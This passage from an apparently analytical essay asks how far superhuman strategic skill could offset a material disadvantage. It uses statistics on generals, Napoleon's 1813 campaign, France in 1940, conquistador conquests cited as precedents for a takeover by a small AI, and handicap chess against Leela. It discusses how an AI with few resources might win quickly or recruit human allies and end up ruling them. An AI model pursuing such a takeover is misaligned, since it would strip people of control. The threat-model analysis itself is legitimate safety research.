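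Poor measurement can also make a share too low. If half the variance in historians' ratings of generals were random error, a true share of 10 per cent would be measured as 5 per cent, and a true slope of 0.32 as 0.22. Hindsight raises the measured share, because historians tend to rate winners highly.

### How small advantages add up

A correct share of variance may still mislead because it describes a single event. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) asked how much of the variance in the outcome of one turn at bat in major-league baseball comes from differences in batters' skill. He counted a hit as 1 and a failure as 0, and assumed that batters' success rates average 0.270 with a standard deviation of 0.025. The variance of skill is then 0.025², and the variance of the outcome is 0.27 × 0.73. Dividing the first by the second gives a share of about a third of 1 per cent.

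Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, thought this was much too small, so he asked his department's staff and graduate students to estimate the share. The median of their 61 guesses was 25 per cent, about 75 times too high. He then considered a manager choosing between batters well above and well below average. This doubles the standard deviation of skill and so quadruples its contribution to the variance, but the share is still only 1.3 per cent. Yet the better of two such batters, at 0.320, gets about 45 per cent more hits than the worse one, at 0.220.

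Skill matters more over a season because the batter brings the same skill to hundreds of turns at bat, while good and bad luck tend to cancel out. On Abelson's figures, skill would explain about 61 per cent of the variance in batting averages over 500 turns. He warned that this applies only when an effect accumulates through repeated episodes. A war decided by one battle is more like a single turn at bat.

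The biostatistician James Hanley argued in an unpublished reply to Abelson that the paradox was smaller than it seemed. An outcome with only two possible values is hard to predict, even for someone who knows the batter's average exactly. The same is true of who wins a battle. In the invented example, the skill gap explains 5 per cent of the variance in the margin of victory but only about 3 per cent of the variance in who wins.

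If the commander who wins 59 per cent of his battles fights a campaign of 21 independent battles, he has about an 80 per cent chance of winning most of them. Across many such campaigns, the skill gap would explain just over half of the variance in the total margin. An optimist who cites the 5 per cent therefore has to explain why the advantage would not accumulate from battle to battle.

But battles in a campaign are not independent. The same two countries supply the armies each time, so a general who is short of troops in April is probably still short in May. If the balance of material, which explains 20 per cent of the variance in the example, stays the same throughout the campaign, the commander's chance of winning most of the 21 battles falls from 80 to about 67 per cent. Even a thousand battles would not raise it above 69 per cent, because luck averages out over many battles but a permanent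 shortage of men does not.

Battles also affect one another. A victory may destroy the enemy's best corps and make the next victory easier, so that a small advantage grows faster than calculated. Or the enemy may learn from a defeat and refuse to fight on the same terms again, as the coalition did with Napoleon in 1813. A commander who loses his whole army in the first battle has no chance to show his skill in another twenty. By Abelson's argument, a 5 per cent share per battle may greatly understate the effect of generalship on a war, but the 80 per cent is not an estimate for any real war.

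### Beyond the human range

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic case against inferring causes from shares of variance in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). His example was heritability, the share of variance in a trait that goes with genetic differences. Lewontin argued that a trait can be completely heritable in one population and still change drastically when the environment does, which is why doctors can treat some inherited metabolic disorders. He was responding to some psychologists and geneticists who had inferred that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change.

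He mainly argued that an analysis of variance is "local", meaning that it holds only for the population and circumstances studied. Genetic variance in a trait may be small because genes hardly affect the trait, or because everyone in the population carries the same versions of the genes that matter most. The analysis gives the same number in both cases. The optimist and the pessimist have the same dispute, with generalship in place of genes. Northcott later extended the criticism and argued that analysis of variance is a poor tool for measuring the strength of causes at all.

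Lewontin also doubted that one can divide credit between causes that work together. If two men lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. But when one man lays all the bricks and his partner supplies the mortar, comparing the two volumes cannot show who contributed more to the wall. Soldiers and plans look more like mortar and bricks than like two bricklayers. In the invented example, their effects add up, which is the only case in which Lewontin accepted that shares can reveal how causes work. But a general with 50,000 men can outflank, feint or keep a reserve, while one with 50 has fewer plans to choose from, however clever he is. If the value of a strategist's skill depends on resources in this way, skill would help an AI with few resources less than the example suggests.

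The slope may also get steeper as skill increases. Lewontin described traits that barely respond to genes or environment within the usual range of conditions but respond strongly outside it. Similarly, staffs, drill and standard procedures might protect an army from ordinary differences in commanders' skill but much less from extraordinary ones. Nobody has shown this, but the possibility means that a shallow slope among human generals is compatible with a steep one at higher levels of skill.

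Better statistics would not settle the matter. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2005) give the example of a model in which each extra year of education raises a person's annual income by $1,000. The model also implies that 50 extra years would raise it by $50,000, which is implausible because most students would be past retirement age by then. King and Zeng prove that if two models fit equally well at the centre of the data, the maximum difference between their predictions elsewhere grows with the distance from the data. The usual margins of error don't reflect this, because they are calculated on the assumption that the model is right. King and Zeng argue that searching for a better model is futile without better data, a better theory or a different question.

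In the invented example, if skill gaps follow a bell curve, only about three battles in a thousand have a gap of more than three standard deviations. A historian with 1,000 battles could not tell whether the slope stays constant or goes flat beyond that point, so he could not say whether a commander ten standard deviations ahead would win 99 per cent of his battles or 75 per cent. Even a much larger share of explained variance would not have helped him. Shalizi fitted a straight line to simulated data in which the true relationship was a curve that fell and then rose, and the line still "explained" about 75 per cent of the variance.

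The optimist therefore needs a reason to expect the slope to flatten early. Even if it went flat at three standard deviations, an AI would win three out of four otherwise even battles, which is a large advantage. The most plausible reason is that a given army can do only so many things, so once a commander has found the best plan available, more intelligence cannot improve it. But the share of variance is no evidence that human commanders come close to finding the best plan.

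Lewontin's argument and the formula are enough to support the pessimist's claim that the share sets no limit. The stronger claim that a superhuman strategist would win nearly every even battle also requires the slope to continue well past the best human commanders and the differences among human commanders to be small.

### How alike are human commanders?

The same share of variance can imply very different advantages for an AI, depending on how widely human commanders differ in skill. Suppose that generalship could be scored in points, that the gap in generalship accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in results, and that an AI were 100 points ahead of its opponent. If the standard deviation of the gap between human commanders were 10 points, the AI would be ten standard deviations ahead and would win 99 per cent of otherwise even battles, provided the slope stayed constant. If the standard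 deviation were 50 points, the AI would be only two standard deviations ahead and would win 68 per cent. A wide human range would mean that past battles had already included large differences in skill, and that these had changed the results only modestly.

There is good reason to doubt that the range of skill among commanders is narrow, because armies have often chosen them for reasons unrelated to skill. Until 1871 officers in much of the British army could buy their promotions. In the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln made Nathaniel Banks, a former Speaker of the House with no military experience, a major general because Banks had political support that the Union needed. The Union army also did not favour its better captains for promotion. Stalin had many of the Red Army's most senior officers shot shortly before the Second World War, and their replacements rose much faster than they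 otherwise would have.

This evidence has an advantage over lists of famous blunders because it concerns how armies picked their generals, not how the battles turned out. But a bad method of selection can still produce good generals, such as Wellington, who bought his early promotions. A system that lets in both talented and untalented men would produce a wide range of skill, and the pessimist's argument depends on a narrow one.

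The range of ability among commanders narrows because governments dismiss generals who keep losing and because commanders on both sides of a long war learn from each other. Shawn Woodford suggests that most commanders fall into a broad middle band of competence, with a few at the extremes, which would fit both kinds of evidence.

The pessimist can reply that even the distance from Banks to Napoleon may be small compared with the distance from Napoleon to the best possible general. This is conceivable, and the example with points shows how much would follow from it. But this differs from the claim that generals are alike because armies select and train them in similar ways, and the history of promotion supports neither claim very well. Human generals probably differed greatly by human standards, but nobody knows how large those differences were by any other standard.

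### Chance and ignorance

In the invented example, skill and material together leave 75 per cent of the variance unexplained. This remainder includes everything the statistician has not measured. Lewontin described the corresponding term in his own equation as covering whatever the researcher has not consciously accounted for and "assumed to be random". Some of the remainder may be luck, but it may also include events that a better strategist would have foreseen.

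Abelson began his work on baseball after an argument about this distinction. He claimed that freak events decide many games, such as the wind catching a ball, a runner slipping in the mud, or a batter's swing being off by an amount too small to predict. His colleague answered that skilled players cope better with wind and mud, and that an athlete's coordination has causes that can be studied. Abelson did not try to settle the deeper question.

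Mauboussin defines luck as whatever is out of your control, so what counts as luck depends on who you are. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and Eisenhower launched the invasion of Normandy on the 6th. German forecasters, who had far fewer reports from the Atlantic, thought a landing unlikely, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel had gone home to Germany. The break in the weather was bad luck for Rommel, but Eisenhower had made it part of his plan. Eisenhower's advantage came largely from better information, so a cleverer German forecaster with the same few reports might have done no better.

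Suppose that a quarter of the total variance in the invented example comes from things that no human commander foresees but a better mind could, such as fog at dawn or an enemy corps commander's hesitation. A strategist who was equal to his opponent in every other respect, but fought only when these things favoured him, would win two battles in three. If the same quarter were pure chance, he would win half. The records of past battles would look the same either way, because none of the commanders foresaw any of it.

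The figure of two in three is generous in one respect, because it rests on the assumption that the enemy will fight whenever the strategist likes. Some events are also so sensitive to small causes that even an excellent mind could predict them only minutes ahead, when it is too late to move an army. These are reasons to think that the foreseeable part is smaller than a pessimist might fear, but they do not show how small it is. To show that a battle's outcome was foreseeable, someone has to foresee it, and battle records contain only what human commanders foresaw.

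## Histories of wars: lost wars and conquests by small forces

A history of a whole war also covers what happened after each battle, which battle records leave out. Between mid-August and mid-October 1813, for example, Napoleon won one major battle in Germany and lost one. A ranking like Arsht's, which scores each general on his own battles, would count that as a draw. But his subordinates lost four more battles in the same two months, and he lost control of Germany.

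The weakness of such histories is that historians choose the cases knowing how they ended. A collection of great victories by countries that later lost the war will suggest that brilliant generals achieve little, while a collection of empires that fell to a few hundred adventurers will suggest that cunning can overcome almost any odds. Neither collection can show how often such things happen, which would take a list of all the great victories or all the adventurers. But one case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, and a well-documented case may show how it happened.

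### Winning battles and losing wars

Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz in 1805, and Hitler's armies won at Kiev in 1941 and in many earlier battles. Nolan points out that all three men lost the wars they had started. In History News Network's *The Short War Illusion*, he adds Agincourt, which Henry V won in a war that England eventually lost, and Tannenberg, where Germany crushed a Russian army in 1914.

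Nolan's explanation is that great powers can survive terrible defeats. A country that loses an army can raise another if its people are willing to keep fighting and its government can find the men, money and weapons. The victor's success also alarms other countries, which join the losing side. The war then becomes a contest of endurance, and the victor of the early battles runs out of soldiers first. In his view, Russia survived 1812 and the Soviet Union survived 1941 because they could absorb losses that would have defeated a smaller country. Nolan accepts that generals matter "on some level", but thinks war is too complex for even a genius to control.

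Nolan's choice of cases accounts for some of this pattern. In *The allure of battle*, a review of Nolan's book, Mandel (2018) notes that the book concentrates on the biggest wars among the major powers. One reason a war becomes very big is that nobody wins it quickly, so choosing the biggest wars tends to exclude quick victories. For example, Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, so that war never grew to the size of a world war.

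The pattern also depends on where one war ends and the next begins. Austria made peace less than four weeks after Austerlitz, so the battle decided the war Napoleon was fighting at the time. It is a victory in a lost war only if all his wars up to 1815 are counted as one.

A more serious problem is that most of the losers on Nolan's list had attacked richer countries or provoked richer coalitions. They would probably have lost under ordinary generals too, and sooner. Their defeats are evidence that excellent generalship could not make up for a large material disadvantage in a long war. They are little evidence of how much generalship would matter between sides with similar resources.

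Starting such a war may itself have been bad strategy. In December 1941, with his army stuck outside Moscow and Britain undefeated, Hitler declared war on the United States. A strategist better than Hitler in every respect would have avoided fighting the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States at once, rather than repeating his campaigns with cleverer manoeuvres. Prussia's chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, came closer to this in 1866 and 1870, when he kept the other great powers from joining Austria or France. Cathal J. Nolan accepts that Prussia's victories at Königgrätz and Sedan in those wars were decisive, but strategy was not the only cause. Modern War Institute's *Cathal J. Nolan, The Allure of Battle* also credits fast mobilisation by railway and, against Austria, a better rifle, and notes that Paris held out for months after Sedan.

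Nolan's own explanation leaves a large role for strategy. He praises leaders who stayed behind fortifications, avoided decisive battles and assembled coalitions, and he writes that Napoleon's enemies outthought him in Russia. His evidence therefore counts against seeking one great battle, but it does not show that better strategy would be of little use.

Fighting a long war takes resources. A great power with a superhuman adviser could choose to fight one, but an AI that controlled only a few data centres could not wear down a country. It would have to win quickly or get other people to supply the resources, and Nolan's cases suggest that quick victories over great powers seldom last.

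### The Trachenberg Plan

In May 1813 Napoleon beat the Russians and Prussians at Lützen and Bautzen. According to *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany*, he came within hours of destroying the coalition at Lützen. But he had lost 180,000 horses in Russia the year before, so he had too little cavalry to pursue a beaten enemy. He also lost about twice as many men as the coalition in the two battles. In June the two sides agreed to a truce.

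Austria used the truce to join the coalition, which then formed three armies. Schwarzenberg had 220,000 men in Bohemia, Blücher had 105,000 in Silesia, and Bernadotte, a former marshal of Napoleon's, had 140,000 in the north. According to History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*, the plan the allies drew up at Trachenberg still allowed a battle with Napoleon in some circumstances. The Austrians wanted less risk, and a week later the allies agreed that if Napoleon himself approached one of the armies, it would retreat while the other two advanced.

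The rule relied on the fact that Napoleon could command only one army at a time. If he chased one opponent, his supply lines grew longer and his subordinates had to face the other two. The first three weeks went as follows:

1. On 21 August Napoleon attacked Blücher, who retreated for several days.
2. Schwarzenberg marched on Dresden, Napoleon's main base. Napoleon turned back to save it, leaving Marshal Macdonald with about 100,000 men to deal with Blücher.
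3. On 23 August Bernadotte's army beat Marshal Oudinot at Grossbeeren, just south of Berlin.
4. On 26 August Blücher, who had guessed that Napoleon was gone, turned round and beat Macdonald on the Katzbach river.
5. On the same day Schwarzenberg attacked Dresden. Napoleon arrived unexpectedly, but Schwarzenberg stayed to fight and lost, despite his much larger army.
6. On 30 August part of Schwarzenberg's retreating army trapped the French corps that was chasing it, under General Vandamme, at Kulm.
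7. On 6 September Marshal Ney tried again to reach Berlin, and the Prussians beat him at Dennewitz.

*Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany* gives these losses:

| Battle | French commander | French losses | Coalition losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossbeeren | Oudinot | Over 3,000 | Over 1,000 (Prussians only) |
| Katzbach | Macdonald | 30,000, including the retreat | Under 1,000 on the day |
| Dresden | Napoleon | 10,000 | 38,000 |
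| Kulm | Vandamme | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| Dennewitz | Ney | 21,500 | 9,700 |

In less than a month, the French lost 150,000 men, and another 50,000 were sick. History of War's *Buildup to the battle of Leipzig, 25 September -15 October 1813* describes how, for most of September, Blücher advanced whenever Napoleon left and retreated whenever he came back. In October the three armies closed in on Leipzig. *The 1813 Campaign in Central Europe* (2022) says that Napoleon, tired of chasing them, let them surround him there because he hoped for a decisive battle. The battle began on 16 October, and by the 19th he was retreating to France. History of War points out that this last stage did not really follow the plan, because Blücher was now pressing for a battle with Napoleon himself. But by then the plan had worn the French army down enough for the coalition to risk one.

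Weaker commanders had therefore found a way to deal with a better one without matching his skill. They had to know where Napoleon was, resist the temptation to fight him, and trust one another to advance. This is good evidence for the optimist, with two reservations. The plan could work only because the coalition had three large armies and could lose 38,000 men at Dresden without collapsing. The coalition also needed time to learn. Napoleon had been beating coalitions since the 1790s, and *The 1813 Campaign in Central Europe* calls this the first plan of operations that he could not overcome. If a strategist won the first war completely, its opponents would have no chance to devise such a plan.

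The plan also exploited the fact that Napoleon, however skilled, could be in only one place at a time. His skill did not help Macdonald on the Katzbach because Napoleon was in Dresden. Copies of one AI commander would not share this limit.

The table probably overstates the difference between Napoleon and his subordinates, so it is weaker evidence that human commanders differ greatly than it may appear. It compares parts of the same army in the same weeks. At Dresden the coalition lost nearly four men for every Frenchman, while in the other four battles the French lost about three and a half for every coalition soldier. But the coalition was trying to avoid Napoleon and fight his subordinates, so it met them in conditions more favourable to itself. In May, when the coalition was still willing to fight him, his losses had been much worse than at Dresden.

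### France in 1940

Germany attacked France in May 1940 and defeated it in six weeks, which is perhaps the best modern example of a plan that defeated an enemy of equal strength. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, counts 135 German divisions against 151 Allied ones and judges the two sides roughly equal, except that Germany had the larger air force.

General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, expected the main attack to come through central Belgium, as it had in 1914. He planned to send his best and most mobile troops there at once, partly to add the Belgian and Dutch divisions to his own. This left weaker troops in the centre of his line, behind the wooded hills of the Ardennes and the river Meuse. The Germans attacked in the north with enough force to hold his attention and sent most of their tanks through the Ardennes. They crossed the Meuse around Sedan and drove to the Channel,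 which cut off the armies in Belgium. Those armies were 240 kilometres from the breakthrough and already fighting, so they could not get back in time to stop the German advance.

The plan mattered. The Germans had first intended to attack just where Gamelin expected them, but Hitler rejected that plan as too predictable and adopted one by General Erich von Manstein. Under the earlier plan, the same German army would have run into the best French and British troops. It might still have won, but very probably not in six weeks.

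Manstein's plan was also a gamble. The jacket of *Strange victory* (May, 2000) says that Germany's top military leaders all thought an attack on France was unlikely to succeed. The tanks had to race to the coast with an exposed flank 300 kilometres long. In *Germans invade the Low Countries*, the historian Adam Tooze says that the Germans knew they would lose the war if the plan failed. HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, a review of Karl-Heinz Frieser's history of the campaign, says that a merely decent Allied performance should have stopped the Germans.

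Weisiger uses this case to argue that an AI might find the best available gamble, but it would still be a gamble. He reasons from game theory that a competent opponent avoids being predictable, so no plan can be sure to beat him. Even a very skilful footballer taking a penalty cannot know which way the goalkeeper will dive if the goalkeeper picks a side at random.

But Gamelin did not choose at random. He planned for only one German attack, and he moved an army from reserve to the far northern end of his line. He overruled his subordinate General Georges, who warned that the main attack might come in the centre. The odds therefore depended on how well the German planners understood him. Someone who could predict his decisions would have seen much less risk in Manstein's plan than the German generals did. Weisiger's limit applies against a truly unpredictable opponent, but human commanders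 are often at least partly predictable.

The plan also needed an army that could carry it out. Frieser found that German units usually acted on orders within minutes, while the French seldom took less than two or three days. The Germans had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators. When General Maxime Weygand replaced Gamelin, his new headquarters had only one telephone, and its operator took a two-hour lunch break. With faster communications, the French might have recovered from Gamelin's mistake, so Manstein's plan alone does not explain the German victory.

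Nolan writes that the Germans were "more lucky than good in France", and a year later they gambled again by invading the Soviet Union. Suppose that the attacks on Poland, France and the Soviet Union each had a 70 per cent chance of success. The chance that all three would succeed was about 34 per cent. If a better strategist had raised each chance to 90 per cent, it would have been 73 per cent. On these invented figures, better planning more than doubles the chance of winning all three, but a country that stakes its survival on each attack still has a 27 per cent chance of losing at least one.

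### Conquests by small forces

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, offered three conquests of the early sixteenth century as precedents for a takeover by a small AI. He argued that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly even if it is only somewhat better than the enemy in technology and strategy, knows little about the place, and has leaders who are fighting among themselves. He concluded that an AI might not need god-like technology to take over. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

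| Conqueror | Target | Men at the start | Local allies | Epidemic | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | Aztec empire | About 500 | 80,000–200,000 warriors by the final assault | Smallpox, partway through | Steel, horses and guns against wood and stone |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | Inca empire | 168 | Local peoples and some Inca generals | Yes, along with a civil war | Much like Cortés's |
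| Afonso de Albuquerque, from 1506 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 | Yes | No | Better ships, armour and cannon, though some enemies had more guns |

Historians first dispute that the forces were small. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, only about one in 80 to 200 of Cortés's soldiers was Spanish, and by Kokotajlo's figures the two sides may have been about equal in number. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala, who supplied warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the country. Restall reports in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

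Kokotajlo counts the alliances as evidence of skill, since Cortés had to persuade people to join him. But Tlaxcala had been resisting the Aztecs for decades, and it fought the Spaniards before deciding they would be useful. Its leaders had their own strategy, but they misjudged the outcome. According to Carballo, a victorious city in Mexico normally taxed the cities it defeated and left them to run their own affairs, so the allies did not expect Spain to rule directly. Kokotajlo takes this as a warning and imagines a war between two groups of humans, one of them with AI advisers, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers of the winning side.

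Disease is the usual alternative explanation. Macmillan's textbook *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox helped Cortés take Tenochtitlán as much as military resources and strategy did. When readers raised this point, Kokotajlo replied that the disease also struck Cortés's allies, and arrived only after he had captured the emperor and fled the city. In Peru the epidemic came first. It killed the Inca emperor and many of his court, and two of his sons then fought a civil war.

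Even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the Inca army, Pizarro's 168 men would still have been vastly outnumbered. But an army that has lost most of its commanders may be far weaker than an intact army of the same size. Pizarro also avoided fighting it by arranging a meeting with the new emperor, Atahualpa, and taking him prisoner in an ambush. Atahualpa had about 40,000 men nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The ambush was cunning, but it worked because so many people obeyed a single ruler.

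Weapons helped in all three cases, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and full training would not have conquered Mexico, though nobody can test this. He also doubts that all three leaders were exceptional commanders, because that would be too much talent from one small region. He suggests that they had experience instead. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

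If Kokotajlo is right about experience, these conquests are weaker evidence about intelligence than they first appear. He supposes that an AI's greater intelligence might substitute for the conquistadors' experience, but the cases cannot show this. An AI could read every account of the conquests, as many people have, and still never have dealt with a suspicious ally or a mutinous crew.

It is also unclear how cunning Cortés was. According to HistoryNet, before his alliance with Tlaxcala he underestimated the Aztecs and overestimated the allies he already had. The story that he meant to rule the empire by holding its emperor hostage goes back to his own letters to the king of Spain. He had launched his expedition illegally, so he had good reason to make its success look planned. A Not Even Past review of a later book by Restall questions what 250 badly injured and poorly supplied men could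 have expected from such a plan. There is better evidence for his skill in the siege of Tenochtitlán. The historian Fernando Cervantes says in Mexico News Daily's *Historian’s book strives to better understand Mexico’s Spanish invaders* that Cortés noticed that the island city depended on imported supplies and decided to starve it. But Cervantes also thinks the Spaniards could not have won on their own.

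Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such conquests by people from the same small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures. He also predicted from the first two cases that a third would exist, and then found Albuquerque. But he was looking for a success, and a search for failures could have found Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with the same kinds of weapons as the successful conquistadors, and only four of them reached Mexico. Narváez had no emperor to capture and no large alliance of local peoples to join.

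Albuquerque's campaign is the best of the three as evidence for strategy, because no epidemic helped him and some of his enemies had plenty of gunpowder. He also chose an aim that suited a small force. A thousand men could not occupy India, but with good ships they could choose which port to attack, and with a fort they could hold it. But he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and his plan did not entirely succeed. Kokotajlo says the plan was complete by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Without Aden, Portugal could not close the Red Sea to its rivals' trade.

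## Chess with missing pieces: how far skill replaces material

Chess gives a better measure than war of how far skill can replace material. Nobody can say how much more skilful Albuquerque was than the rulers whose ports he attacked, or how many extra ships his skill was worth. In chess, players have ratings, pieces have conventional values, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Games in which such a program starts with pieces missing therefore test superhuman skill against a material advantage of known size.

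### Measuring skill and material

The Elo formula counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half. If one player's rating is D points higher, his expected score is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, 200 gives 76 per cent and 400 gives 91 per cent. The formula also converts scores into ratings. A program that scores 50 per cent against players rated 2400 has a *performance rating* of 2400, even if it starts every game without a rook. A typical International Master is rated about 2400, and a grandmaster needs 2500.

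Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. A player who starts without a queen has 30, so the opponent has 1.3 times as much.

### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, whose rating is about 1100, played Stockfish 14 at full strength with various pieces missing. Stockfish took about a second per move, and he mentions no time limit on his own moves.

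| Stockfish starts without | Material ratio in titotal's favour | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1.30 | About 90% |
| Two bishops | 1.18 | About 50% |
| Rook | 1.15 | About 2% |
| Knight | 1.08 | None in a few games |

With an extra queen, he avoided risks and exchanged pieces whenever he could. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, a lead of 39 points to 30 becomes 27 to 18, and the ratio rises from 1.3 to 1.5. Exchanges also simplify the board, so the program has fewer ways to set traps.

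When Stockfish played without a rook instead of without two bishops, its handicap was only one point smaller, but the game was much harder for him. He lost about 20 games before he drew one, and played about 30 more before he won. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so in the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time his extra rook could join in, he had usually lost most of his lead. Reserves that arrive after a battle has turned are likewise worth less than the same number of troops present from the start.

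Extra material seems to offset a much larger rating gap in games against a program than in games between humans. An 1100 player who scores half against a program rated 3549 with a two-bishop advantage has used six points of material to make up for a gap of about 2,450 rating points. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whom titotal quotes, estimates that a 1400 player can give an 1100 player a knight and still break even, which makes the knight worth only about 300 rating points. At his own level of about 2400, he could give a knight to a student rated 1800. He thinks a knight is worth perhaps 50 rating points among eight-year-olds, because they often lose pieces by accident.

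A human who gives odds to a weaker player knows what mistakes to expect and can play for them, which Stockfish does not do. titotal suspected that a grandmaster playing without a rook might do better than Stockfish would, by setting traps that an amateur would find difficult.

### Programs that play for mistakes

Stockfish chooses moves by assuming that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a rook down, almost every move loses against the best replies, so it picks the one that loses most slowly. A player who wants to win from such a position should use *exploitative play*, which means choosing a move that the opponent is likely to answer badly, even if a perfect opponent would punish it.

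Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be beaten in the long run, but won't beat anyone either. A player facing someone who always plays rock should always play paper, although this leaves him open to scissors.

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that volunteers built on the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its developers first adapted it to odds games with a setting called contempt, which makes it treat its opponent as weaker. They then trained versions of its neural network, the part that judges positions and suggests moves, by having them start with a piece missing against a network that imitated human play. Each version took between 100,000 and 500,000 games to train, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

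In February 2025 the developers also changed how the program looks ahead. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes the method he invented for this:

1. The program explores possible moves and replies, which branch out like a tree.
2. In an ordinary search, it keeps shifting its attention towards the replies that turn out best for the opponent. The longer it searches, the better its imagined opponent plays.
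3. In the new search, it stops revising the opponent's replies after a small number of visits to a position. From then on it chooses among them at random in the proportions it has already found, mistakes included.
4. It continues to improve its own moves as usual.

Joshi tested both methods with a queen missing, against the same opponent each time. A node is roughly one position examined.

| Nodes searched per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, search assuming a fallible opponent |
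|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the program did worse at 20,000 nodes than at 800, because a deeper search finds the reply that defeats each trap, and the program then abandons the trap. If the percentages are read as expected scores, the two methods differ by about 450 Elo points at 20,000 nodes with the same pieces. Against people online, the new method added about 150 points.

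The special networks had already made a large difference. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which Leela started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two, a score of 83 per cent. Komodo Dragon, an earlier program, had scored 33 per cent in three matches against grandmasters at the same handicap and time limit, with three wins, eight draws and ten losses. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different, but Komodo Dragon was already far too strong for any grandmaster in an ordinary game.

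Part of Leela's improvement may come from learning to fight with less material, which ordinary programs seldom have to do, rather than from exploiting human weaknesses. In the discussion thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) argues that Leela is right to avoid exchanges against any opponent, not only humans, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. He thinks the odds programs would also do better than ordinary ones against traditional engines, though probably by a smaller margin.

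titotal's experiment tested a program that was superhuman at ordinary chess but not designed for his situation. In 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the queen-odds program's performance on Lichess, a chess website, at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. titotal's Lichess rating was 1600 in slower online games. Even against the lowest figure, the Elo formula gives him a score of about 9 per cent. The developers estimate that each extra point of material is worth roughly 70 Elo, so he would need about six more points, or more than another rook, to break even. An extra queen was enough for him to beat Stockfish, but it would probably not be enough against a program built to play without one.

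### Grandmasters with an extra piece

The best evidence from slow games comes from Jerusalem, where 19 strong players played Leela on 29 November 2025. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and prize money for wins and draws gave them a reason to try. Leela started 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. The opponents' average rating was 2166, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives Leela a performance rating of 2321. Leela ran on home computers, played up to 12 games at once and moved at blitz speed.

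Two features of the event suggest that this rating is too low. Twelve of the 17 players who received a rook were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. Leela also tends to accept an early draw by repetition if it is still far behind. Weaker players took these draws while stronger ones played on. Leela's performance against titled players was 2417, but that higher figure comes from only 17 games.

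The table adds results against some of the world's best players. The first number under "Time limit" is minutes per player for the whole game, and the second is seconds added per move.

| Leela starts without | Time limit | Opponent | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 + 30 | Jerusalem players, average 2166 | 31 | 71% |
| Rook | 3 + 2 | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 59 | 75% |
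| Rook | 3 + 2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 14 | 68% |
| Knight | 3 + 2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 16 | 88% |
| Knight | 60 + 30 | Joel Benjamin | 8 | 44% |
| Queen, with Black missing a knight | 3 + 1 | Jeffery Xiong | 34 | 41% |
| Queen | 1 + 0 | Players rated over 3000 on Lichess | 446 | 81% |

Leela won 39 blitz games against top-50 grandmasters, drew 11 and lost nine. Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost his match against Leela by 4.5 to 9.5 despite having an extra rook. With an extra knight, he won the first of 16 games and lost 13 of the rest, including ten in a row. That was still better than the record of other top-50 players, who had scored 4 per cent in 80 games at that handicap without a win, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Nakamura also drew a match of bullet chess, in which each player has only a minute or so, when Leela played without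 its queen.

Benjamin is the only grandmaster in the table who played at a slow time control, and he won his match. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that Leela moved almost instantly because of a limit on its search. The match took place in January 2025, a month before the developers added the new search, so Leela might do better in a rematch.

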